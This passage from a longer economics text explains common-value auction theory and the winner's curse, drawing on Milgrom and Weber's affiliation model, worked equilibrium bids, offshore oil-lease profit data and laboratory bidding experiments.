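This holds even if some of the rules are foolish, and the bidders need not all use the same one.

### Affiliated estimates

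Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, built a model that includes both Wilson's model and private-value auctions as special cases. Each bidder's value can depend on its own information, its rivals' information, and other facts, such as an appraisal only the seller has seen, so the model also covers sales that mix common and private values.

The model's main assumption is that all these variables are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. Suppose two companies each get a high or a low estimate. Both get a high one 35% of the time, both get a low one 35% of the time, and each of the two mixed results occurs 15% of the time. The estimates are affiliated because the product of the chances of the two matching results, 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, is at least as large as the product for the two mixed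 results, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With more than two possible levels, the same comparison has to hold for every pair of higher and lower levels, which makes affiliation stricter than ordinary positive correlation.

Estimates can be affiliated even if the experts' errors are independent. A high estimate suggests a rich tract, and rivals' estimates also tend to be high on a rich tract. Independent private values are also affiliated, because the two products in the definition of affiliation are then equal.

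Affiliation allows Milgrom and Weber to prove that there is an equilibrium in which higher estimates lead to higher bids, so the bidder with the highest estimate wins. They then use it to compare the revenue from different auction rules. For a first-price auction they follow Wilson's derivation, which starts from a bidder who considers bidding slightly more. The change has two effects. The bidder pays more for everything it would have won anyway, and it also wins in a few extra cases, when the best rival estimate is practically equal to its own. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost balance at every estimate x:

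[v(x) − b(x)] × f(x) = b′(x) × F(x)

Here b(x) is the bid of a bidder whose estimate is x, and b′(x) is how fast the bid rises with the estimate. Given that the bidder's own estimate is x, F(x) is the chance that the best rival estimate is below x, and f(x) is the probability density of the best rival estimate at x. v(x) is the object's average value when the bidder's estimate and the best rival estimate are both x. This assumes that bidders care only about average profit.

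### A worked bid

Kagel and Levin use a laboratory auction design that makes this calculation simple. The experimenter draws the true value x₀ at random from a known range. Each of the n bidders then receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of x₀, and everybody knows ε.

Suppose the true value x₀ lies between $50 and $250, ε is $30, and a bidder receives an estimate of $150. Based on this estimate alone, x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere from $120 to $180, so the bidder's best guess is $150. But the bidder will win only if $150 is the highest estimate.

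On average, n random estimates divide the interval from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε into n + 1 equal gaps, each 2ε/(n + 1) wide. With four bidders the gaps average $12. The highest estimate is typically one gap below the top of the interval, which is $18 above the true value. A bidder who learns that $150 is the highest of four estimates should therefore lower its guess to $132. In general,

E[x₀ | x is the highest of n estimates] = x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

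The correction is 60% of ε with four bidders and 75% with seven. It applies to estimates at least ε away from either end of the range, here from $80 to $220. Closer to the ends, a bidder can also rule out some values because they lie outside the range.

A bid of $132 would break even on average, which gives the bidder no reason to take part. It does better by bidding less, because the wins it gives up would have earned nothing on average and it makes a profit on those that remain. With L as the lowest possible true value, the equilibrium bid is

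b(x) = x − ε + [2ε/(n + 1)] × exp[−(n/2ε)(x − L − ε)]

The last term reflects the bottom of the range and quickly becomes negligible as the estimate rises above it. With four bidders, it adds $12 to the bid at an estimate of $80 but only 11 cents at $150. Most bids are therefore close to x − ε, the lowest value the object could have given the estimate x. The discount of ε is the sum of the correction for winning, ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), and a strategic margin, 2ε/(n + 1).

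| Bidder with an estimate of $150 | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for winning | $18.00 | $22.50 |
| Average true value if it wins | $132.00 | $127.50 |
| Strategic margin | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| Estimate minus ε | $120.00 | $120.00 |
| Exact equilibrium bid | $120.11 | $120.00 |

The bidder stops near $120 because the expected gain from bidding another dollar would only match the expected cost. With four bidders, it wins a quarter of the time, so paying an extra dollar when it wins costs 25 cents per auction on average. The higher bid also wins one more auction in 60, when the best rival estimate is almost equal to its own. The object is worth $135 on average in those cases, so each extra win brings an average profit of $15, or 25 cents per auction.

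The winner's average profit, called the strategic margin, depends on having information that nobody else has. Milgrom and Weber point out that if two bidders have the same estimate, they compete away each other's profit. A third bidder with a less accurate but independent estimate may still make money.

### Why extra rivals can raise or lower a bid

An extra rival increases the part of the discount that corrects for winning but reduces the strategic margin. With more estimates, the highest is likely to be further above the true value, so the winner has more overestimation to correct for. But the second-highest estimate is also likely to be closer to the highest, so a bidder that shades its bid by a given amount is more likely to lose.

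In the uniform design these effects cancel, and the bid stays near $120 whether there are four bidders or seven. The very small fall from $120.11 comes from the term for the bottom of the range. With other kinds of error, the effects may not cancel. The next table shows the equilibrium discounts for normally distributed errors when the true value could lie anywhere in a very wide range. All figures are in standard deviations of the error.

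| Number of bidders | Correction for winning | Strategic margin | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.15 | 2.02 |

The corrections equal the expected disappointment from choosing among n equally good options, where n is the number of bidders, because all n bidders are estimating the same value and the winner's estimate is the highest.

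Adding a third bidder reduces the strategic margin by more than it increases the correction for the winner's curse, so everyone should bid more. From the fifth bidder onwards, the correction grows faster than the margin shrinks, and everyone should bid less. The best bid fractions for oil leases followed the same pattern. Wilson mentions a similar result from an unpublished model of bond dealers with normally distributed estimates. The gap between their buying and selling prices is the estimates' standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on how many dealers there are.

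In some auctions only one of the two effects is present. If values are private and independent, a bidder learns nothing from winning about what the object is worth to it, and extra rivals raise first-price bids. In a second-price auction, the bidder's own bid does not set the price, so it has no reason to add a strategic margin. Milgrom and Weber show that the equilibrium bid is v(x), the object's value assuming the bidder's estimate is tied for the highest. With a common value, extra rivals lower this bid. In the uniform design, a bidder with an estimate of $150 bids $135 against three rivals and about $129 against six.

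A bidder who ignores what winning reveals accounts only for the strategic effect. Kagel and Levin describe a completely naive bidder, who treats the estimate as a private value. If everyone bids this way in the uniform design, the discount is about 2ε/n. With four bidders, an estimate of $150 leads to a bid of $135, which loses $3 on average when it wins. With seven, the bid rises to about $141 and the average loss to about $14. The rational bid barely changes between the two cases, but Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that bidding became more aggressive in larger groups.

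With more bidders, the seller may receive more even when each bidder bids less on a given estimate, because the highest estimate is likely to be higher. In the uniform design, the winning bid averages about 2ε/(n + 1) below the true value, which is $12 with four bidders and $1 with 59. Wilson proved in 1977 that, under certain conditions, the winning bid in a common-value auction approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows. Milgrom generalized the result in 1979. His condition is, informally, that whatever the true value is, some possible estimate would make a bidder nearly certain that the object is worth at least that much. In the example, an estimate of $150 rules out any value below $120, and with enough bidders someone will overestimate by nearly ε. Milgrom presents the condition as necessary and sufficient, but *Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding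 in common value auctions* gives a counterexample in which it is not necessary.

### What the theory predicts, and what it requires

The theory predicts the adverse selection effect of winning but not the winner's curse. In the four-bidder example, the object is worth $18 less than the winner's estimate on average, yet the winner makes about $12. A bidder who understands what winning implies can always avoid an expected loss by bidding low enough or not bidding.

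A rational winner can still lose money on a particular tract. With four bidders and normal errors, about a quarter of rational winners pay more than the object's true value, even though the average profit across all such winners is nearly half a standard deviation of the error. This risk is hard to see in the uniform design because no estimate can be wrong by more than ε. Losses by individual winners are therefore weak evidence of a winner's curse, and average losses over many auctions are much better evidence.

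To make the correction, a bidder has to know how large the errors in the estimates can be. Theorists usually assume that every bidder knows the exact probability distribution of every other bidder's information, which Engelbrecht-Wiggans calls a "very strong" assumption in practice. Suppose everyone in the uniform example believes that estimates can be wrong by at most $20, but the true limit is $30. A bidder with an estimate of $150 will then correct too little and bid about $130. With four bidders, the winner's average profit falls from $12 to $2. With seven, the winner loses $2.50 on average.

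The bidder also needs to know how many rivals it faces, which a sealed auction may not reveal until after it has bid. If bidders with normally distributed errors expect four participants and 20 turn up, the winner loses 0.36 standard deviations on average. Friedman and others suggested treating the number of bidders as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Engelbrecht-Wiggans reports that bidder counts in federal offshore lease sales did not appear to fit this distribution. In some sales the counts had two distinct peaks, which could happen if some tracts attract many more bidders than others.

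Finally, the equilibrium assumes that the rivals make the correction too. If the three rivals in the uniform example are naive, the best bid for a bidder with an estimate of $150 is still $120, but the bidder wins only 8% of the time instead of 25%. Its average profit per auction falls from about $3 to 71 cents. If it matches the rivals' bids to win more often, it loses money, as they do. With other kinds of error, the best bid can change, as it did in the oil-lease example when the rivals became more aggressive.

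Wilson, who advised the US government and bidding companies on offshore leases, found that executives had trouble understanding the adverse selection effect and were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in improving their valuations. According to the Academy, equilibrium theory mainly describes players who have had a chance to learn from experience or otherwise coordinate their expectations. Oil companies that wait years to find out what a tract was worth get few such chances.

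## Whether bidders really overpay: oil leases and laboratory auctions

The US government records the bids on its offshore leases and the oil and gas that each lease later produces, so economists can check whether the winners paid too much.

In 1987 Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that oil companies that won tracts in the first offshore sales lost money on average on those with seven or more bidders. Kagel and Levin, who report the result, note that a winner's curse could explain it if the companies allowed too little for the larger adverse selection effect in crowded auctions. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred another explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, and a company preparing a sealed bid would probably have expected about that many. Its bid therefore suited the usual level of competition but was too high for an unusually crowded tract.

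Companies that misjudge the number of rivals in this way should still make a profit over all their tracts, and these companies did. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) reproduces figures from the 1987 paper for 1,056 *wildcat* tracts, which lie in areas where nobody has drilled. The government sold them between 1954 and 1969, and the winners made an average of $1.22 million per tract in 1972 dollars. This profit is on top of a 5% annual return, because the calculation discounts later receipts at that rate. Such a profit is hard to reconcile with the claim by Capen, Clapp and Campbell that companies had earned a lower return in the Gulf than a credit union would have paid.

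### What the wildcat tracts turned out to be worth

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) compared bids with outcomes more thoroughly in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*. They studied 1,260 wildcat tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. They valued each tract's production up to 1991 at sale-date prices, then subtracted drilling costs and the government's one-sixth royalty. Undrilled tracts counted as zero. The average tract was worth $10.5 million in 1982 dollars and the average winning bid was $6.2 million, leaving an average profit of $4.3 million.

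Hendricks and his coauthors also measured competition differently, by counting *potential* bidders, meaning the large companies that bid on a tract or on others nearby. This count is closer to what a company knew when it bid, because oil companies' scouts can see which rivals are surveying an area but not which tracts those rivals have rejected. Even where all twelve of the largest bidders were potential rivals, a tract received only 4.25 bids on average.

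| | Six or fewer potential bidders | Seven or more potential bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tracts | 501 | 752 |
| Average winning bid | $2.76 million | $8.51 million |
| Adverse selection effect of winning | $2.73 million | $6.13 million |
| Expected profit as a share of tract value | 65% | 38% |

The third row compares all the tracts on which a large company bid a given amount with the tracts it won at that amount. The tracts it won were worth millions of dollars less, and the difference was larger where there was more competition, as the theory predicts. (The estimates are rough, with standard errors of $1.18 million and $1.61 million.) The companies earned about the same number of dollars per tract on contested tracts as on less contested ones. If they had ignored the effect, they would have earned much less on the contested tracts, or lost money there.

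This result also supports the explanation that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred. Winners lost money where unexpectedly many companies bid, but not where a company could have foreseen many rivals.

Making a profit is a weak test, since a company could profit and still bid too much. Hendricks and colleagues therefore also tested whether the bids were the right size. In equilibrium, the expected gain from bidding slightly more equals the expected cost, and this condition reveals what a company must have believed about the tract:

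implied value = b + G(b)/g(b)

For a company that bids b, G(b) is the chance that the best rival bid is lower, and g(b) is the probability density of the best rival bid at b. The implied value is what the company must think the tract is worth if its best rival has an equally high estimate. Suppose a company bids $5 million and has a 60% chance of winning, and each extra $100,000 would raise that chance by one percentage point. Then g(b) is 0.1 per million dollars, and the implied value is 5 + 0.6/0.1 = $11 million. If tracts whose top two bids were both near $5 million turned out to be worth $11 million on average, the company judged the value correctly.

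On the more contested tracts, the implied values matched the outcomes over most of the range of bids. On the less contested ones, companies that bid more than about $1 million had overestimated what the tracts were worth and so bid too much, though they still made money. A model in which bidders ignore what winning reveals failed for both groups of tracts. Unlike the other large companies, Texaco bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before that average is adjusted for which tracts it won.

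Two features of the calculation make the companies' bidding look better than it was. Oil prices rose sharply after 1973, which probably led to more production than anyone had expected at the time of the sales. The profits also leave out the cost of surveys, which losing bidders pay too. At $500,000 per bidder and an average of 3.6 bidders per tract, surveys would use up $1.8 million of the $4.3 million profit.

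The tests also assume that a tract is worth the same to every company. The number of rivals would not affect the value implied by a bid if values were private, but the implied value should fall as rivals are added if values are common. This is because a tie for the highest estimate then means that more companies had lower estimates. But promising tracts attract more bidders, which can hide the fall.

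Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, dealt with this in a study of about 2,500 auctions held between 1954 and 1983. They used the number of companies that already held neighboring leases. These companies can assess the new tract more cheaply, so their presence adds bidders for reasons unrelated to the tract's quality. Once the economists allowed for quality differences that bidders could see but the data do not record, the values implied by the bids fell as the number of bidders rose. If values were private, a pattern this strong would appear only about 2% of the time. Without the allowance, the implied values rose with the number of bidders. The evidence is weaker for tracts that were not next to productive leases, where the 2% figure becomes 17% on one version of the test and 8% on another.

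Compiani and his coauthors did not use the tracts' eventual values, so their result supports the common-value model but does not show whether anyone overpaid. They also estimate that each extra bidder raised the government's expected revenue, from about $1.5 million on a standardized tract with two bidders to $3.6 million with seven.

### Leases next to known finds

A *drainage* tract lies next to one where somebody has already found oil or gas. The company that holds the neighboring lease has drilled there, while outsiders rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they can observe. Hendricks and Porter compare the two kinds of tract in 1972 dollars.

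| | Wildcat tracts | Drainage tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Share that produced oil or gas | 36% | 60% |
| Average number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Average winning bid | $2.67 million | $5.76 million |
| Average profit | $1.22 million | $4.63 million |

Drainage tracts were safer and far more profitable, yet fewer companies bid for them. Hendricks and Porter attribute this to the neighbors' better information. In their sample of 114 drainage tracts, neighbors won 62% of the tracts they bid on and made large profits. Outsiders roughly broke even, losing money on tracts where no neighbor had bid and making money where they had outbid a neighbor.

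If outsiders stayed away altogether, the neighbor could take every good tract at the minimum price, and an outsider who bid slightly more would profit. If outsiders always bid the same amount, the neighbor would bid just above it for good tracts and leave them the bad ones. In equilibrium, outsiders bid unpredictably and often enough to stop the neighbor from bidding very low, and they earn nothing on average. More than two thirds of the tracts in the sample received a bid from at least one outsider.

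Competition between neighbors apparently did not reduce their profits, though it should have. On 74 of the tracts, more than one company held neighboring leases, but fewer than 20 of these tracts received bids from more than one neighbor. Hendricks and Porter conclude that the neighbors coordinated their bids, which no law prevented.

In the early 1980s, Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that both neighbors and outsiders earned a higher rate of return on drainage tracts than companies earned on wildcat tracts. Outsiders should have earned less than wildcat bidders, who all have similar information, because an outsider faces a better-informed rival.

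Kagel and Levin suggest that a winner's curse lowered the returns on wildcat tracts. Drilling next door produces much public information, some of it through spying, and this may have corrected the most optimistic estimates. The leading alternative explanation is that a wildcat lease also gives its owner a chance to find oil and become the informed neighbor at the next drainage sale. Companies should be willing to pay extra for that chance, which lowers the measured return on the wildcat lease.

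Kagel and Levin favor their own explanation because it is simple and fits their laboratory results, in which announced information also helped overoptimistic bidders. The later evidence that wildcat bidders did allow for what winning reveals counts against it. There may also be less to explain than Mead and his coauthors thought. In Hendricks and Porter's sample, outsiders earned about zero on drainage tracts, less than the $1.22 million earned on the average wildcat tract, as theory predicts. Mead's team measured rates of return, while Hendricks and Porter measured profit beyond a 5% return, but this difference does not obviously reconcile the two findings.

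### Large gaps between bids and the suspicion of collusion

Some writers still infer overpayment from the bids alone. In *Winner's curse*, Walls examined deep-water leases in the central Gulf of Mexico from 2000 to 2018. Since 2010, the winning bid on leases with two or more bidders had averaged slightly more than double the next bid. The differences added up to about $2 billion. In 2012, Statoil (now Equinor) bid $126 million more than it needed to win one block. Walls calls such a difference an "overbid" and concludes that companies remain at risk of the winner's curse.

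The gap between the two highest bids measures how much less the winner could have paid and still won. Whether the winner lost money depends on what the tract was worth. On the wildcat tracts of 1954 to 1970, the second-highest bid averaged only 56% of the highest, and the winners still made millions per tract. In one of Walls's own examples, Exxon won a block called Green Canyon 250 with $5.3 million against a rival's $3.2 million. If the block was worth the $30 million that Walls assumes, Exxon paid less than a fifth of its value.

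Walls also calculates a best bid for that block, $4.2 million, which maximizes the chance of winning multiplied by the profit from winning (the estimated value minus the bid). The calculation uses the same estimate of value whether or not the company wins, which was the weakness in Friedman's formula. A company that follows the method without first lowering its estimate can suffer a winner's curse even if it beats the runner-up by only a dollar.

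Some economists suspected that the oil industry complained about overbidding as a way to coordinate lower bids. Kagel and Levin describe the argument, which comes from cartel theory. If companies publicly agree that everyone has been paying too much, each has an excuse to bid less and a reason to expect its rivals to do the same. The Arco vice president who recognized "legalized collusion" in the engineers' plan had seen the same possibility.

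The lease records cannot settle whether the engineers were trying to influence rivals or made an honest mistake. The profits on wildcat tracts suggest that their claim about the industry's poor returns was wrong, but this fits both explanations equally well, because nobody in 1971 had the decades of production data needed to check the claim.

Oil companies also had a more direct way to coordinate, since the law let any of them bid jointly until late 1975. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, found that companies used this option surprisingly little, with joint bids making up only 18.6% of the bids by the twelve largest bidders. One reason may be that a company with a high estimate does better alone when fear of the winner's curse keeps its rivals' bids low. If it joined them, it would save a little on the price but share a valuable tract. The economists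 found no sign that companies that bid jointly in one area avoided competing with each other elsewhere. This makes a wide hidden cartel less likely, though a public call for lower bids could have worked without one.

### Novices and experienced bidders in the laboratory

Nobody outside an oil company sees the estimate behind its bid. In a laboratory, the experimenter can control the estimates and knows the item's true value, which makes bidding mistakes much easier to identify.

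Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first such experiment with 419 business students in twelve classes. The students bid for the value of jars of coins and of paper clips with an assigned value, without knowing that each jar was worth $8. Their average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average. Winners overpaid even though the students as a group guessed too low, because the winners came from the small minority who had guessed far too high.

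The groups ranged from 4 to 26 bidders, and students did not bid less when they had more rivals. The losses were uneven: the average winning bid was above $9 in 23 of the 48 auctions and below $8 in 22. Kagel and Levin point out that a few wildly inflated bids strongly affected the average. The students had no experience and learned nothing about the results until the end, so economists could dismiss the losses as beginners' errors.

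Kagel and Levin gave their bidders a better chance to learn. They used the uniform design, in which each estimate falls within a known distance ε of the true value, and they told every bidder the lowest and highest values the object could have. Anyone could avoid the risk of loss by bidding that lowest value. After each auction, bidders saw all the bids and estimates and the true value.

Novices lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17% of these auctions, and two in five bidders went bankrupt. Of all bids, 59% were above the level at which a winner breaks even on average, as were 82% of the highest bids.

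People who returned for another session did better, but on average they made a profit only in small groups:

| Moderately experienced bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

Bidders with some practice had apparently learned how far to reduce their bids in a small group without learning why. When more rivals joined, they bid higher, even though the danger of overestimating had increased. Bidders with still more practice made profits and responded to changes in the auction roughly as theory predicts. But they still earned much less than the equilibrium profit, and most could have earned more by bidding lower against the rivals they actually faced.

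Professional experience did not protect bidders either. In 1989, Dyer, Kagel and Levin recruited bidders from the commercial construction industry for auctions in which the lowest offer won, as in construction contracts. The professionals suffered a winner's curse much as students did, so whatever had kept them in business did not carry over to an abstract version of the problem.

This makes it risky to generalize from students to oil companies in either direction. The companies have specialists and far more at stake, but they get feedback more slowly than students in a laboratory do. A geologist told one of the economists that when a major oil company's bidding department cut its bids so far that it won very few tracts, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill.

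### Whether the laboratory losses were real mistakes

Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that the overbidding might have been rational. Kagel and Levin gave each bidder some starting money and could not collect any losses beyond it. A bidder with nothing left risks little by bidding high, because the experimenter bears any loss and the bidder keeps any gain.

Kagel and Levin replied that their bidders almost always had enough money left for this not to matter. When ε was $30, a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable against equilibrium bidders, and 48 of the 50 bidders never fell below that. Also, if the objection were right, there would be more overbidding in small groups, where a higher bid does more to improve the chance of winning, but the experiments had found more of it in large groups.

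Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, tested the objection with groups of seven students at the California Institute of Technology. In one version, students also earned money in a second auction held at the same time, and they agreed to work off any remaining debt at $10 an hour. Only one student had to, for about an hour. In another version, each student began with an object of uncertain value and could offer to sell it. The lowest offer won, so a seller who erred sold the object for less than it was worth, giving up money but never going into debt.

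Winners lost money on average in four of the five experiments. In the two experiments with buyers, they lost $1.67 and $3.60 per auction, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $11.13 and $8.85. Losses became smaller and less frequent with practice in all but one experiment. The evidence from sellers is weaker because the stakes were tiny, with average losses of a cent or two.

Cox, Dinkin and Smith went further in 1998 by restoring every bidder's balance before each auction, so that nobody could go bankrupt. Across all their data, this did not change bids significantly. Experienced bidders in some sessions bid more, the opposite of what Hansen and Lott's argument implies. Kagel and Levin caution that these bidders were paid for only a few of the auctions and may have taken the others less seriously.

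People might also overbid because they enjoy winning. Kagel and Levin credit an experiment by Holt and Sherman in 1994 with ruling this out.

### Why people fail to allow for winning

Lind and Plott found that the fully rational model fits the bids better than a model of completely naive bidders, who make no correction for winning, even though the rational model predicts no average losses. Kagel and Levin say one promising explanation is that bidders partly correct for winning.

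Eyster and Rabin formalized this idea in 2000 as *cursed equilibrium*. Each bidder correctly predicts how often rivals will make each bid but underestimates how closely those bids depend on the rivals' estimates. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. At χ = 0 the bidder is rational, and at χ = 1 the bidder thinks rivals' bids reveal nothing about the object. In the uniform design, away from the ends of the range, the winner's average profit with n bidders is

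profit = 2ε/(n + 1) − χε(n − 2)/n

The first term is the rational winner's profit, and the second is the part of the correction the bidder leaves out. With ε = $30, the results are as follows.

| χ | Profit with 4 bidders | Profit with 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| 0.25 | $8.25 | $2.14 |
| 0.4 | $6.00 | −$1.07 |
| 1 (naive) | −$3.00 | −$13.93 |

Bidders with χ = 0.4 make a profit in the small group and a loss in the large one, the same pattern that Kagel and Levin found among moderately experienced bidders. The model also accounts for Lind and Plott's result. With seven bidders and an estimate of $150, the rational bid is $120, the naive bid is about $141, and the bid at χ = 0.4 is about $129, which is closer to the rational bid than to the naive one but still high enough to lose money on average. The model's weakness is that χ describes the size of the mistake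 without explaining its cause, so researchers have to estimate it from the behavior they want to explain.

In *level-k* models, overbidding comes from what bidders believe about each other. A level-0 bidder bids at random, a level-1 bidder chooses the best reply to level-0 rivals, a level-2 bidder chooses the best reply to level-1 rivals, and so on. Level-1 bidders don't correct for winning, which is right given their beliefs, because beating a random bid reveals nothing about the object.

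Suppose level-0 bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from $50 to $250. A level-1 bidder with an estimate of $150 then bids $125 against three rivals and about $136 against six. If everyone bids this way, the object is worth $132 on average when that estimate wins against three rivals and $127.50 when it wins against six. The winner therefore gains $7 on average in the first case and loses about $8 in the second. But with an estimate of $220 against three rivals, the same bidder would offer only $177.50, even though the object must be worth at least $190. The predictions depend heavily on the assumptions about level-0 bidders, who may not exist.

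In second-price auctions, rational bidders should bid less as rivals are added, but Kagel, Levin and Harstad found in 1995 that bids did not change. Level-1 bidders would not change their bids either, because they bid their estimates however many rivals they have. Partly cursed bidders should lower their bids a little, but the drop might be hard to detect.

A third explanation is that people have trouble reasoning about hypothetical events. To bid correctly, a bidder has to imagine winning, work out what that would imply about the other bidders' estimates, and adjust the bid accordingly before knowing who will win. People could fail at this even if they had correct beliefs about the other bidders.

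In 1985, Samuelson and Bazerman studied a bargaining problem that isolates the difficulty. In a typical version, a buyer makes one offer for a company that is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to $100 million to its owner. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer above it. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The average company would be worth $75 million to the buyer, so an offer of $60 million looks attractive. But the owner accepts it only if the company is worth less than $60 million to them. The average company in that range is worth $30 million to its owner and $45 million to the buyer, who loses $15 million. Any accepted offer up to $100 million loses a quarter of its amount on average, and higher offers lose more, so the buyer should offer nothing.

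Kagel and Levin include this kind of bargaining among the settings where the winner's curse appears. The buyer has no rival bidders to misjudge, and the owner's rule is simple, so mistaken beliefs about other bidders cannot fully explain the curse.

Making the danger more obvious does not seem to stop novices from overbidding. In a 1999 experiment, Kagel and Levin told bidders that one of their rivals knew the object's exact value, thinking this might make novices as wary as buyers of used cars. The novices did not bid significantly less. With seven bidders and ε = $6, the less informed bidders lost an average of $3.68 each time they won. Novices do lose less in English auctions, where they can watch rivals drop out instead of having to imagine what those rivals know.

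## Auction rules that reveal information before the price is set

A seller can save bidders some of this guesswork by publishing what it knows about the object, or by holding an auction in which bidders watch each other before the price is final. Milgrom and Weber proved that bidders who understand the risk of overpaying pay more on average when they know more. With less information, they bid lower to protect themselves.

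The *linkage principle* explains why revealing information before the price is set can reduce the winner's profit. A winner profits from information that nobody else has. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the price depends on that information alone. If the price also depends on something affiliated with the winner's estimate, such as a rival's estimate or a public appraisal, the winner profits less.

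Let W(x, z) be the average price that a winning bidder pays if its estimate is z but it bids as though its estimate were x. In a first-price auction, W depends only on x. In a second-price auction, the price is the best losing bid, and rivals tend to have higher estimates when z is high, so W rises with z even if x stays the same. In both formats, a winner with the lowest possible estimate expects to pay exactly what the object is worth. The average payment rises with the winner's estimate, and it rises faster in the second-price auction because W also depends on z. Winners with higher estimates therefore pay more on average in a second-price auction than in a first-price auction.

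### How an announcement raises the bids

Take the uniform design again, in which every estimate falls within ε of the true value, and set ε at $30. Suppose the object is worth $132 and four bidders have estimates of $114, $126, $138 and $150. Before the auction, the seller announces that the lowest estimate is $114. If the bidder with that estimate has to bid exactly $114, each of the others should bid $114 plus a third of the distance from there to its own estimate. (With n bidders, the fraction is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)).)

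| Bidder's estimate | Value if it wins, before the announcement | Value if it wins, after | Bid before | Bid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $126 | $108 | $120 | $96 | $118 |
| $138 | $120 | $126 | $108 | $122 |
| $150 | $132 | $132 | $120 | $126 |

Each bidder still assumes that its own estimate is the highest. If $138 were the highest of four estimates, the lowest would typically be about $102. The announcement of $114 is therefore good news for the bidder with $138, and even better news for the bidder with $126, so both raise their bids.

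The bidder with the $150 estimate still thinks the object is worth $132, because $114 is about what it expected the lowest estimate to be. But its rivals are now bidding more, so it has to raise its own bid to keep a good chance of winning. The seller receives $126 instead of $120, and the winner's profit falls from $12 to $6.

The seller gains from announcements on average, but an announcement can lower the price in a particular sale. If the lowest estimate had been $100, the top bidder would have valued the object at $125 and bid about $117, less than without an announcement. Sellers therefore have a reason to publish only good news.

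Milgrom and Weber compared full disclosure with hiding everything, reporting only favorable information, giving a rough summary, and adding random noise. None of these alternatives brings a higher average price than full disclosure, because bidders who know that a seller censors its reports treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose an appraisal is equally likely to be $60, $80, $100 or $120, and the seller publishes only figures of $100 or more. If the seller publishes nothing, bidders infer an average of $70. A seller with an $80 appraisal would therefore rather publish it, and bidders would then infer $60 from silence.

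This reasoning holds only if bidders know that the seller has an appraisal and believe the report. Milgrom and Weber suggest that buyers can trust a report if they have some recourse against false statements, or if the seller is an auction house with a reputation to protect. A seller who can pretend to have no information may still gain by hiding bad news.

### What bidders learn in an English auction

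In an English auction, the bidders themselves supply the information. Milgrom and Weber analyzed a version once used in Japan, in which the price rises continuously, everyone can see who is still bidding, and nobody who drops out can return. With the same four estimates as before, it goes as follows:

1. The bidder with $114 drops out at $114. If everyone else left at that moment, this would mean that all the estimates were $114, and the object would be worth $114 on average.
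2. The others now know that the lowest estimate is $114. The bidder with $126 stays until the average of the two figures, $120.
3. The bidder with $138 stays until the average of $114 and $138, which is $126. The bidder with $150 would have stayed until $132, so it wins and pays $126.

If a bidder's estimate of $150 is the highest, the true value must be at least $120. The lowest estimate, $114, means the true value can be at most $144. The estimates in between don't narrow this range further, so the best guess is its midpoint, $132.

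The next table gives the winner's average profit when everyone bids rationally and ε is $30. The object is worth the same to all bidders, so the seller gains whatever the winner loses.

| Auction | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | $12.00 | $7.50 |
| Second-price | $9.00 | $6.43 |
| First-price, lowest estimate announced | $6.00 | $3.75 |
| English | $6.00 | $3.75 |

Milgrom and Weber showed that this ranking of the three formats holds generally in their model, although some formats can tie. They thought the ranking might explain why, by one estimate, at least 75% of the world's auctions use ascending bids. With two bidders, an English auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, because the auction ends as soon as one bidder drops out.

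### Revenue in the laboratory

These predictions assume that bidders already allow for what winning implies. In their 1986 experiments, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest estimate to moderately experienced bidders. In groups of 3–4, which were making a profit, the announcement raised revenue by only 38% of the predicted amount. In groups of 6–7, which were losing money on average, it cut revenue by $1.79 per auction instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78.

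Kagel and Levin attribute the fall to winners who had been too optimistic until the announcement corrected them. Suppose there are seven completely naive bidders, ε is $30, and the highest estimate is $150. The bidder with that estimate would bid about $141. If the seller announces that the lowest estimate is $105, bidders can work out that the object is worth at most $135, so a winning bid of $141 would be certain to lose money. They can see this without thinking about what winning implies. The announcement may still lead bidders with lower estimates to bid more, but the seller earns less if the top bidder cuts its bid by enough. A seller facing bidders this naive earns more by not announcing the lowest estimate.

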